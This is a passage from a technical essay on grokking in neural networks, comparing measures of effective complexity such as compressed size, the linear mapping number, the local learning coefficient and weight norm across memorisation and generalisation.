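For a single network chosen in advance, the probability that its error on $n$ independent examples is lower than its true error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. To cover all networks at once, one divides a total failure probability $\delta$ among them and gives a network with a $C$-bit description a share of about $2^{-C}$. Solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

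$$\text{true error}\;\leq\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+2\log C+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $2\log C$ pays for stating the length of the description. For subtraction with $p=113$, $n=3{,}830$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square root works out as follows:

| Description | Bits $C$ | Numerator | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of the training answers | 26,121 | 18,129 | 1.54 |
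| Compact network | 1,000 | 710 | 0.30 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.54 is vacuous. More training data would not lower it, because the lookup table grows as fast as $n$ and the term stays near $\sqrt{\tfrac12\log 113}=1.54$. A rule has a fixed length, so its term shrinks as $n$ grows. In theory, the bound can therefore distinguish generalisation from memorisation.

The guarantee for the 1,000-bit network is weaker on unseen pairs, because the bound applies to the error averaged over the whole table, including the training pairs. If the network gets all the training pairs right, its errors all fall on the other 70%, and the bound still allows 43% of those answers to be wrong. For the bound to guarantee better accuracy than random guessing on the unseen pairs, the network would have to compress to about 5,300 bits or fewer.

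The bounds were vacuous for all of DeMoss and colleagues' networks, even the regularised ones, which generalised. A rough calculation shows how far off they may have been. The attention and MLP matrices of a one-layer transformer of this size hold about 197,000 weights, or 6.3 million bits at 32 bits each. If bzip2 saves little on such noisy numbers, a 40-fold reduction leaves about 160,000 bits, while a lookup table for the 2,554 training pairs in the addition task takes only 17,400. The compressed file of a network that has learned the rule may therefore be nine times as large as the lookup table. The fall in size during training is still evidence of simplification, but the final size alone would not show that the network had done better than memorising.

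### How the tolerance and the compressor affect the size

In the finished networks, the size fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of $\varepsilon$, so these curves show no natural tolerance. Under the minimum description length principle, the natural choice is the $\varepsilon$ that minimises the total bits for the model and the remaining data. DeMoss and colleagues used $\varepsilon=1$ to follow complexity through training, which is a loose tolerance. If a network ranks a wrong answer first, the correct answer has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least 0.69. A simplified network with an average loss of 1 could therefore get every training pair wrong.

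The tolerance also makes the size depend on confidence. With two classes, if the correct answer leads by a margin of 2, that margin can fall by 2.7 before the loss rises by 1, while a margin of 8 can fall by 8.5. If a network becomes more confident by strengthening a few directions, it may be possible to round the others more coarsely even though the network's method hasn't changed. Dinh and colleagues' objection also applies, because every layer uses the same $\Delta$ and rescaling two adjacent layers can make it too coarse for one of them.

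The choice of compressor matters because bzip2 works by encoding repeated sequences and can't exploit the regularity of a cosine. Specifying five frequencies out of 56 takes only 29 bits, but bzip2 has to store the resulting waves number by number. A compressor designed to encode waves would produce much smaller files for networks that had learned the circular rule, and the difference in file size between them and memorising networks would probably grow.

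Another way to estimate Kolmogorov complexity is the block decomposition method. Researchers ran a very large number of tiny programs and recorded how often they produced each small pattern of bits. Patterns that many programs produce count as simple. To measure a network, one converts its weights into a few discrete values, cuts the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks, and adds up the recorded complexity of each distinct block, plus a small amount for repeats. The method can't detect patterns that appear only at a larger scale, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues stress that the estimate depends on how one represents the weights.

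Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, applied the method to a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal-sized groups by value, so uniform shrinkage through weight decay couldn't affect the result. The estimate was high at steps 100 and 1,000, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as the network began to generalise, and was lowest at step 100,000. Since each group holds a quarter of the weights throughout training, the drop must come from how the weights are arranged, and the matrices did develop visible horizontal and vertical bands.

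*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) measured compressibility differently and got a different result. It set increasing fractions of the smallest weights to zero and averaged the resulting test accuracies. By this measure, networks that learned steadily could be more compressible than networks that grokked, and compressibility had no relationship with the LLC.

### Counting linear pieces

One can also measure how complicated a network's function is without compressing its weights. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and acts as a different linear map in each, so the number of regions is a natural measure of complexity. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, extended this idea to networks with smooth activations, which have no sharp boundaries between regions. They call their measure the linear mapping number, and its calculation has four steps:

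1. Take two of $N$ inputs, $x^{(i)}$ and $x^{(j)}$, and move from one to the other in a straight line through 21 evenly spaced points.
2. For each output of the network, compute $r^2$, the squared correlation between the output and the distance travelled. It is 1 if the output changes along a straight line and 0 if it traces a symmetric parabola.
3. Average $r^2$ over the outputs to get an entry $L_{ij}$, and set $L_{ii}=1$. Doing this for all pairs gives an $N\times N$ matrix $L$.
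4. Take the absolute eigenvalues of $L$, divide them by their sum to get shares $q_i$, and compute

$$\text{LMN}=2^{S},\qquad S=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i.$$

The linear mapping number is the effective rank of $L$. If the inputs form $c$ groups of equal size, with perfectly straight paths within each group and an $r^2$ of 0 between groups, it equals $c$. Otherwise it is a soft count that need not be a whole number. For example, suppose there are two inputs, and the single output stays constant for the first half of the path between them and then rises in a straight line. The path has two linear pieces, but $r^2$ is 0.8, so the eigenvalues of $L$ are 1.8 and 0.2 and the linear mapping number is only 1.38.

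The same calculation works from any hidden layer to the output, using activations in place of inputs. A deep linear network always has a linear mapping number of 1, however large its weights are. Rescaling ReLU units between layers doesn't change this number either, though it can change the compressed size.

Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks with weight decay on addition modulo 31, the composition of permutations of four objects, and bitwise XOR of five-digit binary numbers. They used 80% of each table for training and measured the linear mapping number from the first hidden layer to the output. This number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation in all three tasks. In the addition run, memorisation came at about step 200 and generalisation at about step 7,600.

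During this fall, the linear mapping number was nearly linear in test loss, whereas the size of the weights had a more complicated relationship with it. This is suggestive, but successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, and two quantities that both fall steadily over thousands of steps will usually correlate. The linear relationship, seen on three tasks, could also depend on the training settings.

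After generalisation, the linear mapping number levelled off on addition and permutations. On XOR it rose again before falling a second time, with turning points near 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues note that these are 5 × 3 and 5 × 4. For each of the five digits, a network can treat the four possible pairs of bits separately, or it can treat (0,1) and (1,0) alike, which leaves three cases. They suggest that the network moved between these two solutions, but they didn't check this by examining its mechanism. If they are right, two networks can both generalise even though one has a linear mapping number a third higher than the other's.

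Whether the linear mapping number shows the change that comes after memorisation depends on the layer used to compute it. When computed from the embeddings or the second hidden layer, it levelled off soon after memorisation. Liu and colleagues explain that the embeddings come before any processing, while the second hidden layer is so close to the output that it follows the training curve. A three-layer network has few layers to try, but in a deep network it would be unclear which to use.

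A low value is also ambiguous by itself, because the network is close to linear at initialisation and most paths between inputs are already fairly straight. As with compressed size, an untrained network can look simple, so the measure is useful only once the network fits its training data.

### Networks that only memorise

Both measures separate the memorising and generalising stages of a single run, where the architecture is the same and training accuracy is already perfect. Neither study matched training loss between the stages, which matters most for compressed size because that measure depends on a tolerance. The changes in both measures line up only roughly with generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues show compressed size falling as test accuracy rises, but don't measure whether one change comes before the other. The linear mapping number starts to fall soon after memorisation and keeps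 falling until generalisation, so the start of the fall gives little information about when grokking begins. Comparing runs with widely different grokking onsets would show whether either measure tracks generalisation or just time since memorisation.

The negative controls are the weakest part of the evidence. DeMoss and colleagues' unregularised networks serve as controls, but they differ from the successful ones in the training methods that make weights compressible. Training with their regulariser on shuffled labels would be a much better test. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) includes a random-data test of a block-based estimate like Zhang and colleagues'. The networks, whose weights take only two values, could only memorise the examples because both inputs and labels were random. The estimate still fell along with training loss, with a correlation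 between 0.72 and 0.77, so a fall in estimated complexity can accompany memorisation.

Liu and colleagues report no negative controls for the linear mapping number, but results for a related measure give reason for caution. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) counts the hidden units that switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of each data point. According to *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), adding up this local count over the whole input space gives something close to the linear mapping number. Humayun and colleagues found that the local count rises while a network fits its data and falls later, including in a transformer that groks modular addition. But the count also rose and then fell when they trained networks on handwritten digits with random labels, and adding more random labels delayed the fall but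 did not prevent it.

Their experiments also show that ordinary learning can happen without this fall. The local count kept rising in an image classifier trained on ImageNet with batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales each unit's inputs during training. Humayun and colleagues attribute the rise to batch normalisation, which pulls the boundaries between linear regions towards the training data.

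Both measures can be computed from training data alone. Compressed size requires the training loss, and the linear mapping number requires no labels, though one has to choose the right layer.

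## Other training transitions: superposition, in-context learning and reinforcement learning

In grokking, the LLC and several other measures of effective dimension fall as a network moves from memorising examples to using a rule. Most of the evidence on other transitions concerns the LLC, which rises in most of them. This suggests that a fall is not a general sign of learning a rule.

### A simple basin against an accurate one

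The free energy formula allows for both directions. Suppose a simple basin has a loss of 0.05 and $\lambda=10$, while a complex one has a loss of 0 and $\lambda=60$. After $n$ examples, their free energies are about

$$F_{\text{simple}}=0.05\,n+10\log n,\qquad F_{\text{complex}}=60\log n.$$

The two basins have equal free energy when $n/\log n=50/0.05=1{,}000$, which happens at about $n=9{,}100$. The simple basin has the lower free energy at $n=1{,}000$ (119 against 414), and the complex basin has the lower free energy at $n=20{,}000$ (594 against 1,099). The switch is abrupt because, near the balance point, each additional 100 examples multiplies the odds in favour of the complex basin by more than 80. As the dataset grows, a Bayesian learner therefore moves from the simple basin to the complex one and the LLC rises by 50, which is the opposite direction from grokking.

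The LLC can fall if the two basins fit the data equally well, because the loss terms then cancel and only the complexity penalties remain. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this case. Among solutions that fit perfectly, those with the lowest LLC receive a growing share of the probability as $n$ increases. But the two-term formula favours the simpler basin at every $n$ above 1, so it does not predict a switch from complex to simple. That switch needs another factor, such as a complex basin with a much larger low-loss region at small $n$. The size of that region affects only the constant terms, which the formula drops.

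The LLCs can also depend on the data. In the experiments on modular addition, the LLC of a lookup table grew with the number of training pairs, whereas the rule's LLC depended only on $p$. A Bayesian learner might therefore memorise the pairs when there are few and use the rule when there are many.

### More data and more training steps

These switches happen as the amount of data, $n$, grows, whereas grokking happens over the steps of a single training run. A Bayesian transition compares separate posteriors, one for each $n$, and doesn't involve training time. On modular addition, the network trains on the same pairs over and over, so $n$ never changes and the formula ranks the basins the same way at step 1,000 as at step 100,000. If the generalising basin has the lower free energy throughout, that might explain why the network ends up there, but it can't explain the delay.

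*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of the two kinds of transition. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. The paper's network is trained to compress six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. Each input has a bias and two weights, which define an arrow in the plane. At many of the points where the loss has zero slope, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents only five of the six inputs, while a hexagon represents all of them.

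| Solution | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

One can check these coefficients by counting parameters. The network has 18. Rotating the whole hexagon does not change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that do and gives $\lambda=17/2$. The pentagon also leaves the sixth input's two weights and its bias free to vary, so 14 directions remain and $\lambda=7$.

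With these values, the two-term formula predicts the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about $n=445$. But the hexagon has larger weights, which the prior makes less likely. When Chen and colleagues added a constant term to account for this, the prediction rose to $n=601$. They then sampled the posterior on ten datasets at each size and found the switch between 600 and 700 examples. The formula's prediction was close, but it needed the constant term, which is rarely known for larger networks.

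Ordinary training only partly matched the Bayesian picture. Chen and colleagues trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 1,000 examples. The loss plateaued at values corresponding to polygon solutions, and the estimated LLC jumped upwards each time the loss dropped. But no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior favours the hexagon at that sample size. They suggest that the move may be improbable at any one step, and note that high barriers in the loss can prevent SGD from making a transition that occurs in the posterior. They started one set of runs close to a square so that training would pass through several high-loss solutions, but only a minority of those runs made any transition.

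They therefore propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that if training moves from one solution to another, the posterior should switch between the same two solutions at some sample size $n$. A switch in the posterior need not have a matching transition in training. Their calculations suggest that the posterior switch exists for most of the transitions they observed. For two others, it would occur at such a small $n$ that they could not tell whether it exists.

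The hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy because, ignoring constants, the formula gives a switch for any move that lowers the loss and raises the LLC. Training usually lowers the loss, so the hypothesis mostly amounts to a prediction that the LLC will rise. The basin account describes grokking as a move to a basin with an equal or lower loss and a lower LLC, and such a move has no antecedent of this kind.

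The theoretical link between SGD and Bayesian inference doesn't resolve this question either. Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive their adjusted posterior for late in training, within a region where the LLC is roughly constant. The posterior describes how the weights spread out within that region, but it doesn't predict when they will move to another.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar transitions in two larger networks. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression in context. Each input is a list of pairs $(x,y)$ followed by a new $x$, and the pairs are generated from a hidden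 vector $t$ by $y=t\cdot x$ plus noise. The network has to infer $t$ from the list and predict the new $y$ without changing its weights.

They divided each run into stages using the LLC alone. They estimated it at many checkpoints, lightly smoothed the curve and differentiated it with respect to the logarithm of training time. They marked a boundary wherever the slope came close to zero, and only afterwards looked for changes in what the network could do.

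| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in $\hat\lambda$ | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Forms induction heads and learns from context |
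| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing identified |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts about zero whatever the context |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns regression from context |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse still on those inputs |
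| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing identified |

The LLC rose in the stages in which the most important abilities appeared. The largest rise in the table came as the regression model learned a general procedure for inferring a new $t$ from examples.

The language model's third and fourth stages are harder to interpret, because a single mechanism, the induction circuit, formed across both. In this circuit, one attention head records at each position which token came before it. A second head, the induction head, uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. The LLC fell while the first head was forming, by only about 3% of its rise up to that point, and rose while the induction head was forming. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may have to do with interactions between heads, but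 they leave this open.

The late fall in the LLC is much clearer in the regression model, where it coincided with worse generalisation. The model became more specialised, continuing to improve slightly on typical inputs while its predictions deteriorated for inputs drawn with more than about three times the usual variance. Many of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, so its output depended on only a handful of directions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains the fall in the LLC, since changing many of the other weights would then hardly affect the output.

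Part of the early rises may come from bias in the estimator, because the checkpoints aren't minima. This bias pushes the estimate up as the loss decreases, so it can't explain the late falls in the regression model.

It is less certain that the boundaries are special. So much changes in a network during training that one could probably find something to report in almost any interval. Repeating the search with randomly placed boundaries would show how much the LLC contributes. Hoogland and colleagues do report that other random seeds gave similar stages, and that Hessian statistics in the regression model did not reveal clear boundaries. They don't claim to have shown a causal connection, and they describe the stages with a falling LLC as an open problem for theory.

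### From a general method to a memorised list

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a transition from general to specialised solutions. They used the same kind of regression task, but drew the hidden vector $t$ from a fixed list of $M$ vectors, which they call tasks. A network can then solve the problem in two ways.

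- Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a mild pull towards zero. It ignores the list and works for any $t$.
- The specialised method stores the list. It weights each stored vector by how well it explains the examples so far, then predicts with the weighted average. Carroll and colleagues call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error.

In symbols, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the examples collected in $X$ and $Y$, the two estimates of $t$ are

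$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}Y,\qquad \hat t_{\text{special}}=\frac{\sum_m q_m t_m}{\sum_m q_m},\quad q_m=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

Suppose, in one dimension, that the list contains the tasks 1 and −0.5, the noise variance is 0.125 (the value used in the experiments) and the network has seen one example, $x=1$ and $y=0.8$. Ridge regression estimates $t$ as $0.8/1.125=0.71$. The specialised method gives nearly all the weight to the first task and estimates 1.00. This is closer than the ridge estimate if the true task is 1, but further away if the true task is 0.7, which isn't on the list.

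The specialised method has memorised the list of tasks rather than the training examples. Every sequence is new, and the method still handles new sequences from the listed tasks well. It is the best possible predictor on the training distribution for any finite $M$, although its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps at many values of $M$. With up to 128 tasks, the networks ended up close to the specialised method, and with 362 or more they ended up close to ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised. The rise began at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128.

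They explain this by a trade-off between loss and complexity, and tested the explanation by estimating the LLC of the finished networks. The networks trained on the largest lists all had about the same LLC, which they take as the LLC of ridge regression. The LLC of the specialised networks rose with the length of the list, $M$. It was lower than that of ridge regression when $M$ was small, and became higher at around the values of $M$ where the networks first passed through ridge regression.

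| Number of tasks | Specialised method compared with ridge regression | Predicted course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Straight to the specialised method |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Ridge regression first, then the specialised method |
| Many | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | Ridge regression throughout |

The intermediate case repeats the two-basin calculation, with the general method in the simple basin and the memorised list in the complex one.

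The explanation fits the broad pattern, but some details don't support it. The LLC of the specialised networks stopped rising above $M=32$, although a longer list of tasks should take more to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may only partly implement the specialised method. They also note that some sampling runs for the finished networks with few tasks had not settled, which usually makes the estimates too low and would exaggerate the crossing. Estimates made during training are also mixed. For the smaller task counts in the intermediate range, the LLC spiked around when the network moved away from ridge regression, but for the larger ones the spike was weak or absent.

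The formula also gives implausible numbers if $n$ is the number of sequences the network has been trained on. With 128 tasks, the network began to leave ridge regression after about 15 million sequences. A Bayesian learner would switch that late only if the difference in LLC were about 910,000 times the difference in loss. Even a loss difference of 0.01 would require an LLC difference of 9,100, while the largest change in the smaller regression model of Hoogland and colleagues was 149. The network therefore seems to leave the simple solution much later than a Bayesian learner would. With 362 or more tasks, it never left during the run, although by the formula a Bayesian learner must eventually prefer the more accurate solution. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change late in training, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian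 learning as possible explanations, but reach no conclusion. They use the formula only for qualitative predictions, and they state that this trade-off doesn't account for grokking.

### An agent that learns to find the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. They replaced the loss with the regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward of the network's policy. The idealised learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to the prior times $e^{-nG}$, where $G$ is the estimated regret and $n$ is the number of episodes. They proved that a version of the free energy formula then holds under certain conditions, for example at an optimal policy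 in an environment that responds without randomness. The switch from a simple policy to a better one comes when $n/\log n$ equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret.

Elliott and colleagues used an 11 × 11 grid in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger reward for reaching it sooner. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The networks went through three phases, and the researchers estimated the LLC of 25 independently trained networks in each phase.

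| Phase | Policy | Mean $\hat\lambda$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese, wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

The LLC rose sharply at each transition while the regret dropped. The most general policy had by far the highest LLC. The second policy is a shortcut that works whenever the cheese is in the corner. Elliott and colleagues point out that if training stopped at this policy, the network would have learned to seek the corner, although its designer may have wanted it to seek the cheese.

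The three phases depend partly on the training settings, which Elliott and colleagues chose because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. When rewards were discounted less per step, some networks skipped the second phase and went directly from the first policy to the third. Nobody has worked out how the theory's idealised distribution relates to where SGD ends up in ordinary training.

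In every run, the LLC gradually fell again after the network had reached the third phase, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute the fall to the network finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Similarly, the LLC of the quadratic networks kept falling after they had grokked modular addition, when their accuracy could no longer improve.

### What the direction can indicate

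Every combination of direction and outcome occurs in these experiments:

| | Network handles more cases | Network handles fewer cases |
|---|---|---|
| LLC rises | Learning regression from context; learning to find the cheese anywhere | Replacing ridge regression with a memorised list, at intermediate $M$ |
| LLC falls | Grokking on modular addition | Late specialisation in the regression model |

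The direction of change in the LLC is more informative together with the loss. If the loss drops and the LLC rises, the network has probably become more complex to fit its data better, through either a new ability or memorisation. If the loss stays level and the LLC falls, the network has probably become simpler while fitting its training data equally well. This may improve its answers on other inputs, as in grokking, or leave them unchanged, as in the last phase of the gridworld.

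Whether the LLC rises or falls when a network adopts a general method depends on what the method replaces. Ridge regression is more complex than a list of a few tasks but simpler than a list of a hundred. In grokking, the rule replaces a table of a thousand or more entries, so the fall in the LLC is unsurprising. If a network learned the same rule without first memorising anything, its LLC might only rise.

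Counts of directions in the activations have a similar problem. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied small transformers that make little progress on an algorithmic task for a long time, then suddenly learn it. During the plateau, the activation vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel, and the networks' outputs tended to be repetitive. Nearly parallel vectors occupy very few directions, so a low count can appear before a network has learned the task. They also found nearly parallel activation vectors early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

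Finding out whether a fall in the LLC reflects a general method requires either a test on cases outside the training distribution or reference values for networks known to use each method. In the regression networks of Carroll and colleagues, the LLC fell late in training at every value of $M$, whether the network ended with the general method or the memorised list, so the curve alone would not have shown which one it had learned.

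## Does a low effective dimension imply a general procedure?

The direction in which effective dimension changes is ambiguous, but a low value in a finished network could still be evidence of a general procedure. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The more examples a lookup table covers, the more the network must store.
2. A rule takes the same amount of storage for any number of examples.
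3. The measure tracks how much the network has stored.
4. The network fits its training data.

If these hold and the effective dimension is too low for a lookup table, the network must have learned a rule. Modular addition seems to suit the argument well because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a lookup table and a much more compact rule can both fit the training data perfectly.

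### Small training sets

As the hackathon's results suggested, a lookup table can be more compact than a rule when there are few examples. For $p=113$, each answer takes 6.82 bits, so a lookup table is as large as a 5,000-bit rule (a figure chosen only for illustration) at about 730 examples, or 6% of all pairs. With fewer examples, a very low effective dimension would point to a lookup table.

The crossover depends on how compactly the network encodes the rule. A rough estimate for DeMoss and colleagues' compressed network is 160,000 bits, which would put the crossover at about 23,000 examples, more than the 12,769 pairs in the whole table. But a real network would also store a lookup table inefficiently, which lowers the crossover, so bit counts alone don't show where it is.

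Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built a theory of grokking on this kind of comparison. A circuit, their term for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores, is efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Larger scores lower the cross-entropy loss once the answers are correct, but larger weights raise the weight-decay penalty. When these two effects balance, the more efficient circuit should be the stronger one. Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, because the network then memorises first and gradually replaces the memorising circuit with the generalising one.

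They illustrated the theory with a simulation that has two fixed sets of answers, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Gradient descent learned only how strongly to use each. Test loss fell after a delay when the fully correct set was more efficient but slower to learn. It never fell when that set was less efficient, and it fell immediately when the network learned both at the same speed. Both sets are lookup tables whose efficiency the experimenters chose, so the simulation shows the effects of a difference in efficiency but not why a rule would be efficient.

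They expect an efficient rule for the reason given in the first two premises. When a training example is added, the network has to change only if it gets the example wrong, in which case it needs extra weight to store the answer. The memorising circuit should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, while the generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same. At some critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient.

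Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers with $p=113$. They trained on random labels to get networks that only memorise. To get networks that only generalise, they trained on large parts of the table and kept the networks whose scores consisted almost entirely of the waves in the circular rule. The weight norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks, but didn't depend on it in the generalising ones.

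This is good evidence for the first two premises, at least if we measure efficiency by weight norm. But the norms varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks had smaller norms than some generalising ones. The norm of a single network can therefore be misleading, even though the trend across many networks is clear.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the whole addition table, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. This threshold hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because weight decay doesn't change which circuit is more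 efficient. They found similar results on most of nine other tasks.

The transformers of Carroll and colleagues also abandoned a general method, but with no change in the training distribution. Ungrokking is useful because the experimenter controls when a lookup table becomes more efficient than the rule. When it does, a measure that tracks storage should fall, at a given training loss, as the network loses the rule. Anyone who relied on the measure alone would mistake that fall for a second round of generalisation.

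Near the critical size, the two circuits could also end up equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 finished with middling test accuracy, which the researchers call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network reached 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million, until its weight norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers speculate that it had found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit.

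The critical size is less definite in practice than in theory. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to end at 70% accuracy, but networks that had already learned the rule ended at 70% with only 800 to 1,000. These networks also reached a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch on the same small sets. Training from scratch therefore doesn't always find the solution with the lowest training loss, and Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) nevertheless compares the critical size to a data-coverage threshold it measured in a network with only about 12,000 parameters.

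### Weight norm as a measure of storage

Weight norm is a useful test of the third premise because it is the easiest measure of size to compute, although it does not count directions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero beyond a certain point, giving an L-shaped curve. Test loss was lowest near that point and higher on both sides, giving a U-shaped curve.

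On this account, a network groks if its weights are too large when it first fits the training data. Weight decay then has to shrink them to the size at which test loss is low. If weight decay multiplies the norm by $e^{-\gamma t}$ after $t$ steps, going from norm $w_0$ to norm $w_c$ takes

$$t=\frac{\log(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.0001$, halving the norm takes about 6,900 steps. In a small network that learned to imitate another, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay, as the formula predicts.

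On an algorithmic task, the norm rose well above its starting value during memorisation and fell below it as the network generalised. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at a small value, the delay before generalisation almost disappeared, which is evidence that the norm affects the delay. Holding the norm small also worked better than the rank caps of Mehendale and Chopra. But the experiment doesn't show that the norm measures how much a network has stored, and in several cases the norm clearly doesn't measure this.

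- The norm can fall while a network is still strengthening its lookup table. In one transformer, Varma and colleagues found that the norm fell from step 200 to step 1,500 although the scores from both circuits were rising. Test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. They suggest that training was removing weights that neither circuit needed, though their method of separating the circuits is approximate.
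- Grokking can happen without weight decay. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples, with initial weights three times the usual size. Test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000 even though weight decay was zero. They infer that training itself had some regularising effect.
- The norm may rise. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes "slingshots" in unregularised networks, in which a spike occurs during a period of growing weight norm in the final layers, followed by a plateau. Some researchers have proposed slingshots as a cause of grokking.
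- A total can hide opposite changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found that most hidden units shrank towards zero during training on modular addition, while a few units with wave-like weights grew. The growth of these units coincided with the improvement in accuracy.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because it relies on weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits. If so, the theory could hold without weight decay, but the norm would still not be a reliable measure of storage in networks where the norm rises.

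Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect effective rank, but effective rank also fell somewhat in the transformers that never grokked.

### The same features at different sizes

If a measure tracks what a network has learned, two networks that have learned the same thing should get similar values. *Grokking vs. Learning* tested this by keeping the data, architecture and regularisation fixed and changing only the scale of the initial weights. Large initial weights led to grokking, while small ones led to steady learning, in which test accuracy rises soon after training accuracy.

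For addition modulo 113, both kinds of network learned waves. A single wave has a Fourier participation ratio of about 0.5, and the average was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steadily trained ones. In a second task, networks classified 16 × 16 grids of +1s and −1s as ordered or disordered. Both kinds of network again learned similar features, with hidden units that tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring cells differ.

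The networks could still differ greatly in how compressible they are when small weights are deleted. If $a$ is the test accuracy averaged over all deleted fractions, compressibility is $1/(1-a)$. A network that classified every test example correctly until it had lost 80% of its weights, and then got every one wrong, would have $a=0.8$ and a compressibility of 5.

On modular addition, reducing the initial weights made the steadily trained networks more compressible but also raised their training loss. It did not affect the compressibility of the grokked networks, so the steadily trained ones could become more compressible than the grokked ones. How a network learns the rule can therefore affect its measured size, and the network that grokked need not have the lower value.

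This result has some limits. The more compressible networks had higher training loss, so the comparison isn't at matched loss. The effect disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and it did not appear on the grid task. In the most extreme case, with stronger weight decay, deleting 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by 5%. But the participation ratio in these networks was almost ten times lower, so they may no longer have had the same features.

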